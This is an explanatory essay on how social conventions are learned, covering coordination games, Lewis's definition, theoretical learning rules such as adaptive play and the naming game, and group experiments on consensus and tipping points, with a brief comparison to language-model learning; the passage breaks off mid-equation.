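# How people learn social conventions by a simple rule, and whether machines can do the same

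## What a social convention is and why learning one is hard

A social convention is an arbitrary way of acting that people follow because they expect others to follow it. Americans drive on the right and the British on the left. Neither side is better, but each driver is better off using the side that others use. Money, dress, forms of address and the words of a language also rest largely on convention, and people learn most of these conventions without anyone explaining them. Philosophers, economists, linguists and computer scientists have tried for decades to work out how. In 2026 three researchers reported that a simple threshold predicts people's choices better than older accounts. One of them, Douglas Guilbeault of Stanford, says that the sudden step from confusion to understanding sets people apart from current AI.

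### Two neighbours on a pavement

Penn Today, the news site of the University of Pennsylvania, introduced the 2026 study with a homely case. Somebody has just moved to a new city and does not know whether to say "hi" to neighbours in passing or to keep their eyes down. Call the newcomer Ana, and suppose that she is about to pass Ben, whom she has never met. Each has to decide before seeing what the other does. If both greet, the encounter goes well. If both walk on in silence, it goes equally well. If only one of them speaks, one feels snubbed and the other feels rude. Score a match as 1 and a mismatch as 0, with Ana's payoff written first:

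| | Ben greets | Ben stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana greets** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana stays silent** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game: the players gain by making matching choices, and several matches are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) has the same table for two friends who want to dine together and do not care which of two restaurants they dine in. Game theorists look in such a table for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only her own choice. Here there are two in which the players match, one where both greet and one where both stay silent. (There is also a third, in which each tosses a fair coin, but then they match only half the time.)

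Let *p* be the probability Ana assigns to Ben greeting her. Greeting then has an expected payoff of *p* and silence one of 1 − *p*, so she should greet if *p* is above one half. To estimate *p*, she needs to know what Ben expects of her, because he will greet if he thinks she probably will. His expectation depends in turn on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. The philosopher David Lewis set out these nested expectations stage by stage in his 1969 book *Convention*. If Ana has a belief at any level, such as that Ben expects her to expect a greeting, she can reason back from it to a choice. But nothing in the game gives her that first belief. Swapping "greets" and "stays silent" throughout the table leaves the payoffs unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs for greeting is an equally good argument for silence.

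*The emergence of consensus* (Baronchelli, 2018) notes that traditional game theory leaves open how players would know which of several equivalent equilibria to play. *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the theory of games in which one match has a higher payoff but is riskier to try for, and concluded that theory alone does not settle which equilibrium a population will reach. The outcome depends on who meets whom, how often people make mistakes and the rule by which they revise their choices.

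The cut-off of one half holds only because both matches have the same payoff and both mismatches have the same payoff. In one of Lewis's examples, a player gets 3 for matching on the first option but loses 26 if she chooses it and her partner doesn't, while the second option gives 1 for a match and nothing otherwise. She should then choose the first option only if she is more than 90% confident that her partner will. How much evidence a sensible person wants before choosing depends on how much she would lose by being wrong.

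### Focal points and Lewis's definition

People nonetheless coordinate, even with strangers and without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students where and when they would try to meet somebody in New York if the two of them could not communicate beforehand. Many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station, the American Economic Association recounts. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called such a solution a focal point, meaning one that stands out as the natural choice although nobody arranged it. Lewis remarks that a focal point could even be uniquely bad, as long as people notice it and expect each other to notice it.

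Ana has no obvious solution like the clock. Greeting does not obviously stand out against silence, and as a newcomer she lacks the history that would make it stand out. Lewis treats precedent as another source of salience. If a group has solved the problem a certain way before, that way is conspicuous, and each person has some reason to repeat it and to expect the others to do the same. Each repetition adds another precedent. His example is his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. It became the practice for the original caller to ring back while the other party waited, though the reverse would have worked almost as well. New residents heard about the practice or learned it from experience, and it lasted for a decade or so, until the cut-offs stopped.

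From cases like this Lewis built the definition from which most later discussion starts. A regularity in how the members of a group act in some recurring situation is a convention if, in every instance of the situation:

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same order;
4. provided that all but one conform, everyone wants the last person to conform as well;
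5. there is a rival regularity, incompatible with this one, that everyone would want the last person to follow if all the others followed it.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fifth clause makes a convention arbitrary. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

Philosophers have attacked nearly every part of Lewis's account, but the common-knowledge condition matters most for the study of learning. If Lewis is right about it, Ana has not fully joined the local convention until she has beliefs about what the whole town believes, which seems a lot to ask. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people whose religion tells them that theirs is the only possible language. They know of no alternative, yet their words are surely as conventional as anyone's. *Establishing conventional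 communication systems* (Barr, 2004) tested the condition with computer simulations in which each agent adjusted its usage after successes and failures with individual partners and had no model of the community as a whole. The populations still arrived at a shared system, and they did so most reliably when agents relied on local rather than system-wide information. Simulated agents are not people, but the result shows that a group can reach a convention without common knowledge of it.

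More recent definitions tend to require less. *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* (Mohan and Biro, 2026) describes conventions as arbitrary, self-sustaining practices that emerge in a population and help to solve coordination problems. The definition at the head of this section also requires less than Lewis's. It keeps his ideas that conventions are arbitrary and that people have expectations about what others will do, but drops the endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

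### Conventions and social norms

People follow both conventions and social norms partly because others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes them by whether following them serves a person's own interest. Someone who expects everyone else to use a certain sign language has every reason to use it too, since she wants others to understand her. With a norm of cooperation, people are tempted not to comply. If all the other flatmates clean the shared bathroom, the last one is better off, in terms of narrow self-interest, leaving it to them.

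The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the encyclopedia follows, adds a second kind of expectation to explain what holds that temptation in check. People who comply with a social norm believe that enough of the relevant group conforms (an empirical expectation), and also that enough of the group expects them to conform and may punish them if they do not (a normative expectation). *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) lists informal punishments such as shaming, ostracism and ridicule, as well as praise and reputation as rewards for complying.

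One test is to ask what a person would do if nobody could see her and nobody would mind. The flatmate might well skip the cleaning, but a driver would still use the same side of the road as everyone else. Lewis makes the same point about the highway patrol. Its fines give him a reason to drive on the right in America, but if the other drivers kept to the left, he would too, despite the fines.

Real cases often mix convention and norm. Bicchieri counts knowing when and how to greet among the norms people learn, and in some towns people will reproach a neighbour who walks by in silence. Lewis expected conventions to become norms, because someone who breaks a convention acts against her own preferences and everybody else's, so the others will tend to reproach her. Margaret Gilbert replied that this tendency does not make approval part of what a convention is, since people could keep to one without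 any thought of enforcing it. Experimenters can create something close to a pure convention by paying anonymous strangers only for matching each other's choices, so that approval and blame have little influence.

### What the learner has to go on

Lewis did suggest how Ana might learn. Someone who has driven around the United States and seen many people drive on the right and none on the left may infer that nearly everyone there drives on the right, and that an approaching driver has seen much the same. In general, a person who has often seen a regularity followed, and rarely or never seen it broken, may infer that it holds across the whole population.

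Lewis gives no number for "often" or "rarely". Bicchieri's definition similarly leaves open how much of the group is "sufficiently large", and according to the encyclopedia, people may differ in what they count as sufficient. Philosophers defining convention can leave the quantity open, but a learner has to settle on one because at some point she has to act.

Learning a convention is hard partly because a newcomer has little evidence. Suppose five of the seven neighbours Ana has passed greeted her. If the town had no convention and everyone decided by tossing a coin, she would still get five or more greetings out of seven about 23% of the time. The chance of at least 25 greetings out of 35, the same proportion, would be under 1%, but few newcomers wait for 35 encounters before deciding what the convention is.

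The examples also conflict. The two silent neighbours may have been distracted, or new in town themselves, or from a street with other habits. Ana might even be tracking the wrong pattern, since her neighbours may greet everyone or only people walking dogs. Lewis points out that any precedent fits many descriptions. Suppose I rang you yesterday, the line went dead, and I rang back. Our practice could be that I ring back, or that the original caller does. If you ring me today and the line goes dead, I should ring back under the first description and wait under the second.

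Learners also usually have no teacher. Some of Oberlin's newcomers heard the rule from a resident, but nobody could state the rule behind many conventions, and nobody could have explained the earliest words because there was no language to explain them in. Bertrand Russell illustrated this problem by joking about a parliament of speechless elders meeting to agree on what to call a cow.

Perhaps the greatest difficulty is that the other people may be learning too. Ana joins a town that may already have a settled habit. In a group that has none yet, everyone keeps revising their choices based on what the others do. A partner may have already dropped the habit you saw five minutes ago, possibly because of what you did. Such a group has no correct answer to discover. According to Baronchelli, when the alternatives are equivalent, the learners' interactions select one by chance, so two identical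 groups may end up with different conventions.

Researchers can measure this difficulty with the naming game, a repeated coordination game in which randomly paired players each propose a name, for a pictured face for instance, and gain if the names match. If two players choose at random from ten names, the chance that both pick any given name is 1/10 × 1/10, or 1/100, so the chance that they match on one of the ten is 1/10. If play continued this way, a player would have a 35% chance (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times) of going ten rounds without a match. Matches become more likely once some names are more popular than others. If half of all choices fall on one name and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, two random players match about 28% of the time, and a player who always picks the leading name matches half the time. Players therefore benefit from spotting a leading name early,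 but an early lead may be due to chance.

### The best option or a good enough one

A sensible learner with such evidence might optimize, which means choosing the option with the highest expected payoff given what they believe. Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics, thought that people more often satisfice, which means they stop looking once something meets their standard of what is good enough. Levitt (2026) applies this idea to information in *The Mysterious Process of Human Learning That Machines Can’t Copy*, an article for Stanford's business school. She writes that people gather only as much information as they need to reach a satisfactory conclusion, and then commit to it. Guilbeault tells her that in everyday life people mostly have to decide on scant evidence and can't get enough to be confident of the outcome.

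That is surely true of neighbours on a pavement, but it does not yet count against optimizing, because an optimizer need not know much. In the study of conventions, optimizing usually means tallying what you have seen and choosing the most frequent option. After five greetings and two silences, an optimizer greets. After four greetings and three silences she greets just as firmly, though one or two more silences are enough to change her choice. A satisficer who demands strong evidence would treat four against three as inconclusive and keep both options open until one was clearly ahead. The two accounts therefore predict different behaviour when one option leads only slightly, and telling them apart requires records of people's actual choices. More information does not necessarily help people form a convention faster. When Mohan and Biro had pairs of people play a colour-matching game, the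 pairs with more information took longer to form one.

### How a language model learns

Levitt contrasts human satisficing with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which she describes as taking in as much information as possible and calculating the optimal solution. This description conflates two kinds of learning. A language model is a neural network, a mass of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In training, the network predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the connections slightly to make the actual next words more probable. Developers usually add further rounds of training. This process is slow and takes vast amounts of data. But a model in use can also pick up a pattern from its prompt, the text that a user gives it. Given a few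 made-up words with their plurals, it will often form the next plural in the same way, although its connections haven't changed, and it loses the pattern in a new conversation without those examples. A model that reads the results of a dozen rounds of a naming game and then proposes a name is relying on this quick kind of learning as well as its training, and it has about as little evidence about the other players as a person would.

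## The learning rules theorists proposed, from the 1990s to 2006

David Hume argued in 1739 that a convention needs neither a planner nor a promise. He wrote that two men rowing a boat pull together by convention, without promising each other anything, and that languages and money gradually become established in the same way. In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, the economist H. Peyton Young (2015) traces the idea that norms evolve through learning back to this passage. But Hume gave no rule for the learning, so we can't use his account to predict what Ana will do after five greetings and two silences.

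From the 1990s, economists, computer scientists and physicists proposed rules for how people learn conventions, and used proofs or simulations to work out what happens when a whole population follows one. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), this later work keeps the core of Lewis's account and concentrates on how groups arrive at conventions.

### Best replies to a sample of recent plays

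In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), Young showed that a group can learn to coordinate without common knowledge and with only a little rationality. Young called the procedure adaptive play. Players come forward at random from a large population, and each of them does the following:

1. Pick *k* plays at random from the last *m* plays of the game.
2. Assume that the partner will choose each option as often as it occurs in that sample.
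3. Choose the option with the highest expected payoff against such a partner.
4. Occasionally, with a small probability ε, make a mistake and choose at random.

The third step is the best-reply rule, which on Ana's pavement means choosing the most common option in the sample. The players are short-sighted because they respond to the past and never try to steer the group. Young thinks this is reasonable in a large population, where one person can hardly change the outcome, but less reasonable in a village with a respected elder.

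Suppose first that nobody makes mistakes. If the last *m* plays were all greetings, every sample contains only greetings, so everyone keeps greeting from then on. In *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, Bokrantz (2010) explains why a group will settle on a convention from any starting point in a broad class of games, provided that players sample only part of the record. Take two people at a narrow door, where exactly one should give way. If both read the same complete record of past collisions, both reach the same conclusion and collide again, possibly forever. Random samples make learning harder for Ana, but they give these two people different evidence, so sooner or later one yields and the other doesn't.

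Mistakes change what happens in the long run, because a series of them can overturn any convention. Bokrantz illustrates this with a stag hunt. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the chance that the partner does so is above two thirds. Mistakes in a little over a third of a sample are therefore enough to make a stag hunter switch to hare, while a hare hunter switches to stag only if mistakes make up more than two thirds. As mistakes become very rare, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare, although everyone would do better hunting stag. In the greeting game the cut-off is one half in both directions, so mistakes favour neither convention.

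These long-run predictions depend on the details of the model. Bokrantz reports that Hurkens let players draw the same past play more than once. A single mistake can then fill much of a sample, and both the stag and the hare conventions survive in the long run. Theorists have also varied how mistakes occur. In the logit version that Young describes, the probability of choosing option *x* is proportional to e^(β*U*(*x*)), where *U*(*x*) is its expected payoff and β measures how sharply the player responds to payoffs. Mistakes that lose more expected payoff are then rarer. In *Social Coordination and Social Change* (1996), Young had players reply only to the previous period's choices, and sometimes repeat their own last choice. Without mistakes, the only states that such a population never leaves are still those in which everybody agrees.

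### Counting and Bayesian updating

Fictitious play is an older rule without sampling. A player counts how often each partner has chosen each option, treats the relative frequencies as the probabilities of that partner's next choice, and chooses a best reply to them. The player remembers every encounter and gives them all equal weight.

The computer scientist Craig Boutilier (1996), in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, studied this rule alongside a Bayesian one for artificial agents that share a goal. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for what others might do, and revises it after each observation to get a posterior. Boutilier used a Dirichlet distribution as the prior, which reduces the revision to counting. The learner gives each option a starting count, here 1, and adds 1 whenever a partner chooses that option.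 An option's expected probability is its count divided by the sum of all the counts.

Suppose two robots gain only if both go left or both go right. Each starts with a count of 1 for left and 1 for right, so each tosses a coin. If both go left, both now have counts of 2 to 1 for left, and they go left from then on. If one goes left and the other right, each expects the other to repeat its move, so they swap sides and fail to match again. Their counts are now level at 2 and 2, and they toss coins once more. Each round of tosses has an even chance of success, so the chance of five failures in a row is 1 in 32.

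Boutilier's robots always choose a best reply to their posterior beliefs. A Bayesian learner could instead choose at random, picking each option with its posterior probability. With the same beliefs, the first learner would make the same choice every time while the second would vary, so calling a person Bayesian isn't enough to predict what she will do.

Boutilier had another worry about agents that never stop learning. If actions sometimes fail, so that a robot trying to go left ends up on the right one time in ten, a run of bad luck can break up coordination that was working. Constant recalculation also takes a lot of computation. Boutilier proposed that agents use the evidence to rule out ways of acting until only one remains, and then stop deliberating. The threshold rule that researchers tested on people in 2026 also includes a point at which the learner commits, but that point is set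 differently.

### Imitation and sampling

Imitators need no beliefs about what their partners will do. The Cultural Evolution Society's *Coordination and norms*, a teaching unit, sets out a version in which each agent picks another at random and compares payoffs. If the agent earns *x*ᵢ and the other earns *x*ⱼ, the agent copies the other's norm with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ))),

where α sets how much a small difference matters. Equal payoffs give a probability of one half, and a better-paid model is more attractive.

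If 60 of 100 agents greet and 40 stay silent, and each earns 1 plus the share of the others who act the same way, greeters earn about 1.60 and silent agents about 1.39. With α at 1, a silent agent who observes a greeter switches 55% of the time, and a greeter who observes a silent agent switches 45% of the time. This small difference makes the majority grow in most runs, and the payoff gap widens as it does. If matching brings no benefit, the two switching rates are equal, and the number of greeters changes at random until one norm dies out, which can take a very long time.

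The simplest imitator ignores payoffs and copies whatever it has just seen. Physicists call this the voter model. One member of a pair adopts the other's option (if both did, they would just swap), and the share of people using each option drifts. Baronchelli notes that an option's chance of eventually taking over equals its current share, so a greeting used by 60 people out of 100 will take over 60% of the time.

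Under the sampling rule, a player chooses each option with a probability equal to its share of memory. Unlike copying the latest encounter, this uses everything the player remembers, but it doesn't amplify a lead either. If greetings make up 60% of everyone's memory, about 60% of the next choices will be greetings, whereas best repliers would all greet. A group of samplers can still become unanimous if each has a limited memory window of two or more encounters. Chance will eventually produce a run of one option long enough to push the others out of everyone's memory, and players can't choose an option they no longer remember. Samplers who never forget can't become unanimous this way, because every option they have encountered stays in memory.

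### Reinforcement in artificial agents

Reinforcement means repeating actions that have worked well. In *On the emergence of social conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) wanted a rule that designers could give to machines without knowing which conventions the machines would need. Their example is a factory whose robots have run for five years when new parts arrive. Either of two attachment widgets will work, but robots that use different widgets find it much harder to join their parts. Nobody could have programmed the robots to prefer one widget, because neither existed when the robots were built. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore required that a rule use only the agent's own experience, without naming particular options or identifying other agents.

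The ban on identities limits how well this model can describe people. Hawkins and colleagues (2021) point out that many influential models of convention, including this one, cannot represent meanings shared with one particular partner, such as the nicknames and inside jokes of friends.

They settled on a rule called highest cumulative reward. An agent adds up what each option has earned it over the last *m* rounds and switches when another option's total exceeds its current option's. They proved that in coordination games, given enough encounters, such agents will reach a convention with probability arbitrarily close to 1 and will never leave it. They also proved that when *n* agents meet at random in pairs, no local rule of this kind can guarantee a convention in fewer than some multiple of *n* log *n* encounters, essentially because it takes that many for every agent to be picked at least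 once.

With two options, this rule is equivalent to a best reply to the choices an agent has encountered. Suppose the payoff is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. An agent that tries A and gets −1 can infer that its partner chose B, as can one that tries B and gets 1. Each encounter with B therefore either lowers A's total by 1 or raises B's by 1, and encounters with A do the reverse. B's total exceeds A's exactly when the agent has encountered B more often than A, whatever the agent itself chose, so an agent that knows only its own payoffs behaves just like one that counts its partners' choices. The equivalence fails with three or more options, because a mismatch no longer reveals what the partner chose.

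Their simulations also suggest that learners do better when they forget some of what they have observed. In 4,000 trials, each with 100 agents and 800 encounters, more than 85% of the group adopted the same option in 3,010 trials when agents kept complete memories, and in 3,298 when agents erased their memories each time they switched options. Old observations can mislead because the group has since changed, but an agent that remembers too little lacks the evidence to choose well. Memory worked best when it covered the last 2*n* to 3*n* encounters in the whole population of *n* agents. Each encounter involves two agents, so this is only about four to six of an agent's own.

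Other reinforcement rules differ in how much of the past they use. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021) compares two of them in games where a sender and a receiver must settle what signals mean. Learners who weigh their full history of success and failure improve slowly and often get stuck with a partly working code. Learners who follow win-stay/lose-shift, keeping a choice after a success and changing it after a failure, use only the last relevant round, which can help them learn quickly. Zschache (2017) simulated another reinforcement rule, melioration learning, and found that agents using it can also establish a convention, depending partly on who interacts with whom.

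### One memory under each rule

Suppose Ben has played twelve rounds of a naming game. His partners proposed "Mary" six times, "Anna" four times and "Sue" twice, and in the latest round he and his partner both proposed "Anna".

Reinforcement also depends on what Ben himself proposed. Say he tried Anna five times and matched three times, tried Mary four times and matched once, and tried Sue three times without a match. At 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, his totals are 1 for Anna, −2 for Mary and −3 for Sue.

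| Rule | What Ben uses | His next proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply to the whole memory, or fictitious play | counts of 6, 4 and 2 | Mary |
| Adaptive play with *k* = 3, no mistakes | three of the twelve rounds, drawn at random | Mary 57%, Anna 31%, Sue 12% |
| Imitation | the latest success | Anna |
| Sampling | shares of memory | Mary 50%, Anna 33%, Sue 17% |
| Reinforcement | what his own proposals earned | Anna |
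| Bayesian, most probable option | counts of 7, 5 and 3, including the prior | Mary |
| Bayesian, drawn from the posterior | the same counts | Mary 47%, Anna 33%, Sue 20% |

If the next partner proposes names in the proportions Ben remembers, proposing Mary will match half the time and proposing Anna a third of the time. Sampling will match about 39% of the time, because Ben will sometimes propose a less common name than Mary. Best reply, which always picks Mary here, does better, and this helps explain its appeal to theorists. *Learning and Equilibrium*, a survey, says that experimental data on how people learn in games are noisy, so theorists have relied on the idea that people use rules that perform well without being too complex.

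The rules are related. In adaptive play with a sample of one, Ben says whichever name he draws, which is the sampling rule. With a sample of all twelve, he always says Mary. Changing only the sample size therefore moves him from one rule to the other.

The behavior of the Bayesian who draws also depends on what he assumes about the group. In the table, Ben treats his partners as a mixed crowd and draws names almost as a sampler would. If he instead thinks the group already has one convention, he might expect each partner to use that name 60% of the time and each of the other two names 20% of the time. Each "Mary" is then three times as likely if Mary is the convention as if it is not. After six Marys, four Annas and two Sues, Ben considers Mary 3², or 9, times as probable as Anna to be the convention, and 3⁴, or 81, times as probable as Sue. If he draws from this posterior, he will say Mary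 89% of the time and look much like a best replier who occasionally slips.

### The minimal naming game

All these learners keep counts, scores or at least a record of recent rounds. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, asked how a large population could agree on a word with as little processing as possible. In their model, unlike the naming game that Ben plays, only one of the two players proposes a name. Each agent has an inventory, a list of the names it knows for some object, which starts empty. At each step, two randomly chosen agents play as speaker and hearer.

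1. The speaker picks a name at random from its inventory, or invents one if the inventory is empty.
2. If the hearer doesn't know the name, the game fails and the hearer adds the name to its inventory.
3. If the hearer knows the name, the game succeeds and both agents delete every other name they hold.

If Ben followed these rules, the match on "Anna" would have erased Mary and Sue, even though he had heard Mary more often. The agents don't track how often a name has worked. Earlier models recorded this as weights on words, but Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels (2008) observe in *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics* that consensus doesn't require them.

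A population of 1,000 agents passes through three phases. In the first, agents mostly meet others who know different names or none, and they keep inventing names until about 500 are in circulation. In the second, the names spread, so agents' inventories grow and begin to overlap, but few games succeed. The success rate after *t* games is about 3*t*/*N*², where *N* is the number of agents, so after 10,000 games it is only about 3%. In the third, which begins soon after the total number of stored names peaks, the success rate rises sharply and one name replaces the others in every agent's inventory. This last phase takes up a smaller part of the whole process in larger populations, so the change looks more abrupt.

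The number of games needed for consensus grows as *N*^(3/2), and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose each agent holds *w* names at the peak. With about *N*/2 names in circulation, the hearer knows the speaker's choice with probability 2*w*/*N*. A failure adds one name to the total, and a success removes nearly 2*w*. Most games still fail at the peak, so the average gain per game is close to 1, while the average loss is 2*w* × 2*w*/*N*, or 4*w*²/*N*. The total has stopped growing, so the gain and loss are equal, which makes *w* proportional to √*N*. The success rate is then about 1/√*N*. Since that rate has been rising as 3*t*/*N*², it takes on the order of *N*^(3/2) games to reach this level.

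The number of games needed to get from the peak to consensus also grows as about *N*^(3/2), because every agent must take part in at least one success and the success rate is near 1/√*N*. There may also be a logarithmic factor, too small to see in the simulations. A population four times as large therefore needs about eight times as many games in total, or twice as many per agent. If every agent starts with one of just two names, the time grows only as *N* log *N*. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) still use the model, taking the 3/2 exponent as their benchmark for groups of language models in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*.

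### Why consensus does not reveal the rule

Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues also proved that their agents are certain to agree eventually, and the proof helps explain why such different rules end in agreement. From any state, one agent might by chance speak twice to each of the others, always using the same name. Each hearer learns the name the first time, if it didn't already know it, and drops all its other names by the second. After 2(*N* − 1) games everyone holds that name alone. Such a run is very unlikely, but its probability *p* is above zero. The chance that the group has still not agreed after *k* stretches of that length is at most (1 − *p*)^*k*, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows.

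The argument relies on two facts about the rule. Once everyone uses the same name, nobody has a reason or an opportunity to change, and from any mixture of names, some sequence of chance events leads to that state. An agent whose partners have all said Mary will say Mary too, whether it chooses a best reply, imitates, samples or repeats what has worked. If memories are limited and there is enough chance in who meets whom or in what they recall, mixed groups eventually agree on one name and keep it. Khan (2021) analyses a whole class of rules this way, assuming only that a player who draws a unanimous sample may respond with a best reply.

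Other features of group behaviour do little more to distinguish between the models. Young finds that models with different kinds of mistakes all produce long stable periods separated by sudden shifts, more uniformity within a community than its members' circumstances would explain, and different conventions in communities that have little contact.

The route to consensus does provide some evidence of which rule agents follow. Under plain copying, a name used by 60 agents out of 100 has a 60% chance of winning, and the number of encounters each agent needs grows in proportion to *N*. In the two-name version of the minimal naming game, the larger faction wins almost surely in a large population. When an agent who knows only A meets one who knows both A and B, each speaks half the time. Both end up with only A if the first speaks, or if the second speaks and says A, which it does half the time.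 A therefore gains from three quarters of these meetings. B gains equally often when an agent who knows only B meets one who knows both, so the name with more exclusive users has the advantage. But a single group in which the majority name won fits both models, and telling them apart would take many groups, or groups of very different sizes.

Records of individual choices are far more useful, if they include what each player had seen beforehand. Rounds in which everyone already uses the same name help little, because nearly every rule predicts that name. The informative rounds are those like Ben's, where the most frequent name differs from the latest successful one. If players in his position said Mary nearly every time, that would count heavily against imitation and sampling. If they said it about half the time, that would rule out best reply without mistakes, but it would still be hard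 to tell a sampler from a Bayesian drawing from a posterior. Researchers began to collect such records from large groups of people in experiments published from 2015.

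## Experiments with groups of people, from 2015

Before 2015, experimenters had watched pairs and small groups of people settle on conventions. Those who worked with larger groups usually made the task easier by offering only two or three options, and by either paying players for group-wide agreement or telling them how popular each option was. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, removed this help to see whether a large group could still reach one convention.

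### Naming a face

They recruited about 500 people through the web and had them play a naming game, mostly in groups of 24 or 48, with one group of 96. In each round the software paired players at random, showed each pair a photograph of a face and gave them 20 seconds to type a name for it. The photograph was the same in every round. If the names matched, each player earned 50 cents. If not, each lost 25 cents, though nobody's balance could fall below zero. The players then saw what their partner had typed and how much they themselves had earned so far. They didn't know how many people were in the group, how many of them they could meet or whom they had just played with, and nobody earned anything extra if the whole group agreed.

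The groups differed in who could meet whom. In the mixed groups, any two players could meet. In others, the players formed a ring, and each met only the two nearest people on each side. In the rest, each player also had four fixed partners, chosen at random from the whole group. Over 25 rounds, a player with four partners meets each of them about six times, while a player in a mixed group of 24 meets each of the others about once.

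The rings did best at first, and in some of them players were matching half the time as early as round 4. Progress then slowed, and after 25 rounds the success rate had not risen above 75% and no name had reached more than 45% of the players. Neighbours had settled on local names, so players at the border between two names kept failing to match. The random networks ended up much the same.

The mixed groups did worse at first because players kept meeting strangers who used other names, so no local convention could form. But then one name spread. In the groups of 24, more than 60% of players were using it by round 12, and all of them were between rounds 20 and 22. The mixed groups of 48 and the group of 96 also settled on a single name. Across all sizes, the most popular name was used at the end by an average of 96% of players in mixed groups, 33% in random networks and 30% in rings.

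People on a ring or a random network might still agree if they played for long enough. When Centola and Baronchelli simulated 48 agents playing the minimal naming game, the random network reached consensus after about 180 rounds and the ring after more than 1,000, far more rounds than people would play in an experiment. The experiments provide little evidence about how the time to consensus grows with the size of a mixed group, because only one group had 96 people. The model predicts that 96 people need about twice as many rounds each as 24 people do, but Centola and Baronchelli describe the two times as comparable.

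The players tried many different names, which suggests that they were not just converging on an obvious one (a focal point, in Schelling's sense). Every group produced more names than it had members, and the groups of 24 came up with between 30 and 83. In two other groups, players had to choose from the ten most popular names for American baby girls in 2012, listed in a different order for each player, and the results were the same.

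Centola and Baronchelli also questioned players from some of the groups afterwards. Everyone who answered from a mixed group could give the group's name for the face, and that name had worked with every partner they met, but none of them knew how many people used it. This is hard to reconcile with Lewis's condition that a convention must be common knowledge.

### Did the players follow the minimal naming game?

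Centola and Baronchelli also used the records to compare individual choices with the minimal naming game, a model in which a match erases every other name from a player's memory. For each choice, they worked out which names the player would have remembered under the model's rules. If the player typed one of those names, they counted the choice as consistent with the model. They found that 95% of choices were consistent, and took this to suggest that recent successes guided people more than their full history did.

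But the test is lenient. Until a player has matched with somebody, the model's memory contains every name the player has come across, so a best replier, an imitator and a sampler would all pass. Rounds played after the whole group agrees don't separate the rules either. Rounds like Ben's are a harder test. He had just matched on "Anna", which would leave only Anna in memory, so typing "Mary" in the next round would count against the model. Later mismatches could put Mary back in memory, and then either name would pass. We can't tell what players did in rounds like his from a single percentage for whole games.

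### Overturning a convention

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) used nearly the same game to test whether a committed minority can overturn an established convention. They let a group settle on a name, then tried to replace it using planted players who always typed the same alternative. The tipping point is the share of the group that this minority must reach to succeed.

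They recruited 194 people and formed ten mixed groups of 20 to 30. A match now earned 10 cents and a mismatch cost 10 cents. In the first phase, the planted players usually typed nothing, and the others played until all but at most two of them were using one name. In two of the five trials, the planted players helped the others agree by all typing the same name. Then the planted players switched together to a new name that had often won in earlier games, such as "Mary", and kept typing it until the end. The others could not tell them apart from ordinary players.

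Each trial compared two groups of the same size, one with a committed minority below 25% and one with a minority of 25% or more. All five smaller minorities failed. *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, the researchers' own summary in Atlas of Science, mentions failures at 17%, 19% and 21%. In the failed groups, a few people switched to the new name but later went back, and by the final round an average of only 6% of the ordinary players were using it. All five larger minorities won over most of their group. Those of 25% to 27% converted between 72% and 100% of the ordinary players in the time available, and one of 31% converted all of them. In the first trial, the successful minority had one more member than the failed one.

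There were only ten groups, but the five largest minorities were also the five most successful. If the size of the minority made no difference, this would happen only once in 252 times.

### Predicting the tipping point

Centola and colleagues had predicted a tipping point near 25% from a model in which people follow the best-reply rule. Centola and colleagues describe the model as follows:

1. Two agents meet at random, and one of them speaks while the other listens.
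2. The speaker says the name it has heard most often in its last *M* turns as a listener, where *M* is the memory window.
3. The listener adds this name to its memory and drops the oldest one.
4. Committed agents ignore all this and always say the new name.

Every ordinary agent starts with only the old name in its memory. The researchers set *M* to 12, the value that best predicted people's choices in the earlier naming experiments. Simulations of 1,000 agents with this memory window had a sharp tipping point at 24.2%.

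A short calculation gives the same figure and shows why the change is so sudden. Let *c* be the committed share of the group and *q* the chance that the next name an agent hears is the new one. An ordinary agent says the new name if that name fills more than half of its memory, and we assume it tosses a coin if there is a tie. We treat the twelve remembered names as independent draws and write *f*(*q*) for the probability that an ordinary agent says the new name.

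Suppose first that 20% of the group is committed. At the start only these agents say the new name, so *q* is 0.20, and the new name has about a 1% chance of winning a majority of twelve draws. The few ordinary agents who switch raise *q* to about 0.21, which leads hardly any others to switch, and the process stops with fewer than 2% of the ordinary agents using the new name.

Now let 25% be committed. About 3% of the ordinary agents switch at first. This raises *q* to nearly 0.28, at which point about 5% switch, then about 7%, and so on until nobody is left to convert. In general, the old convention survives as long as the equation

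*q* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*f*(*q*)

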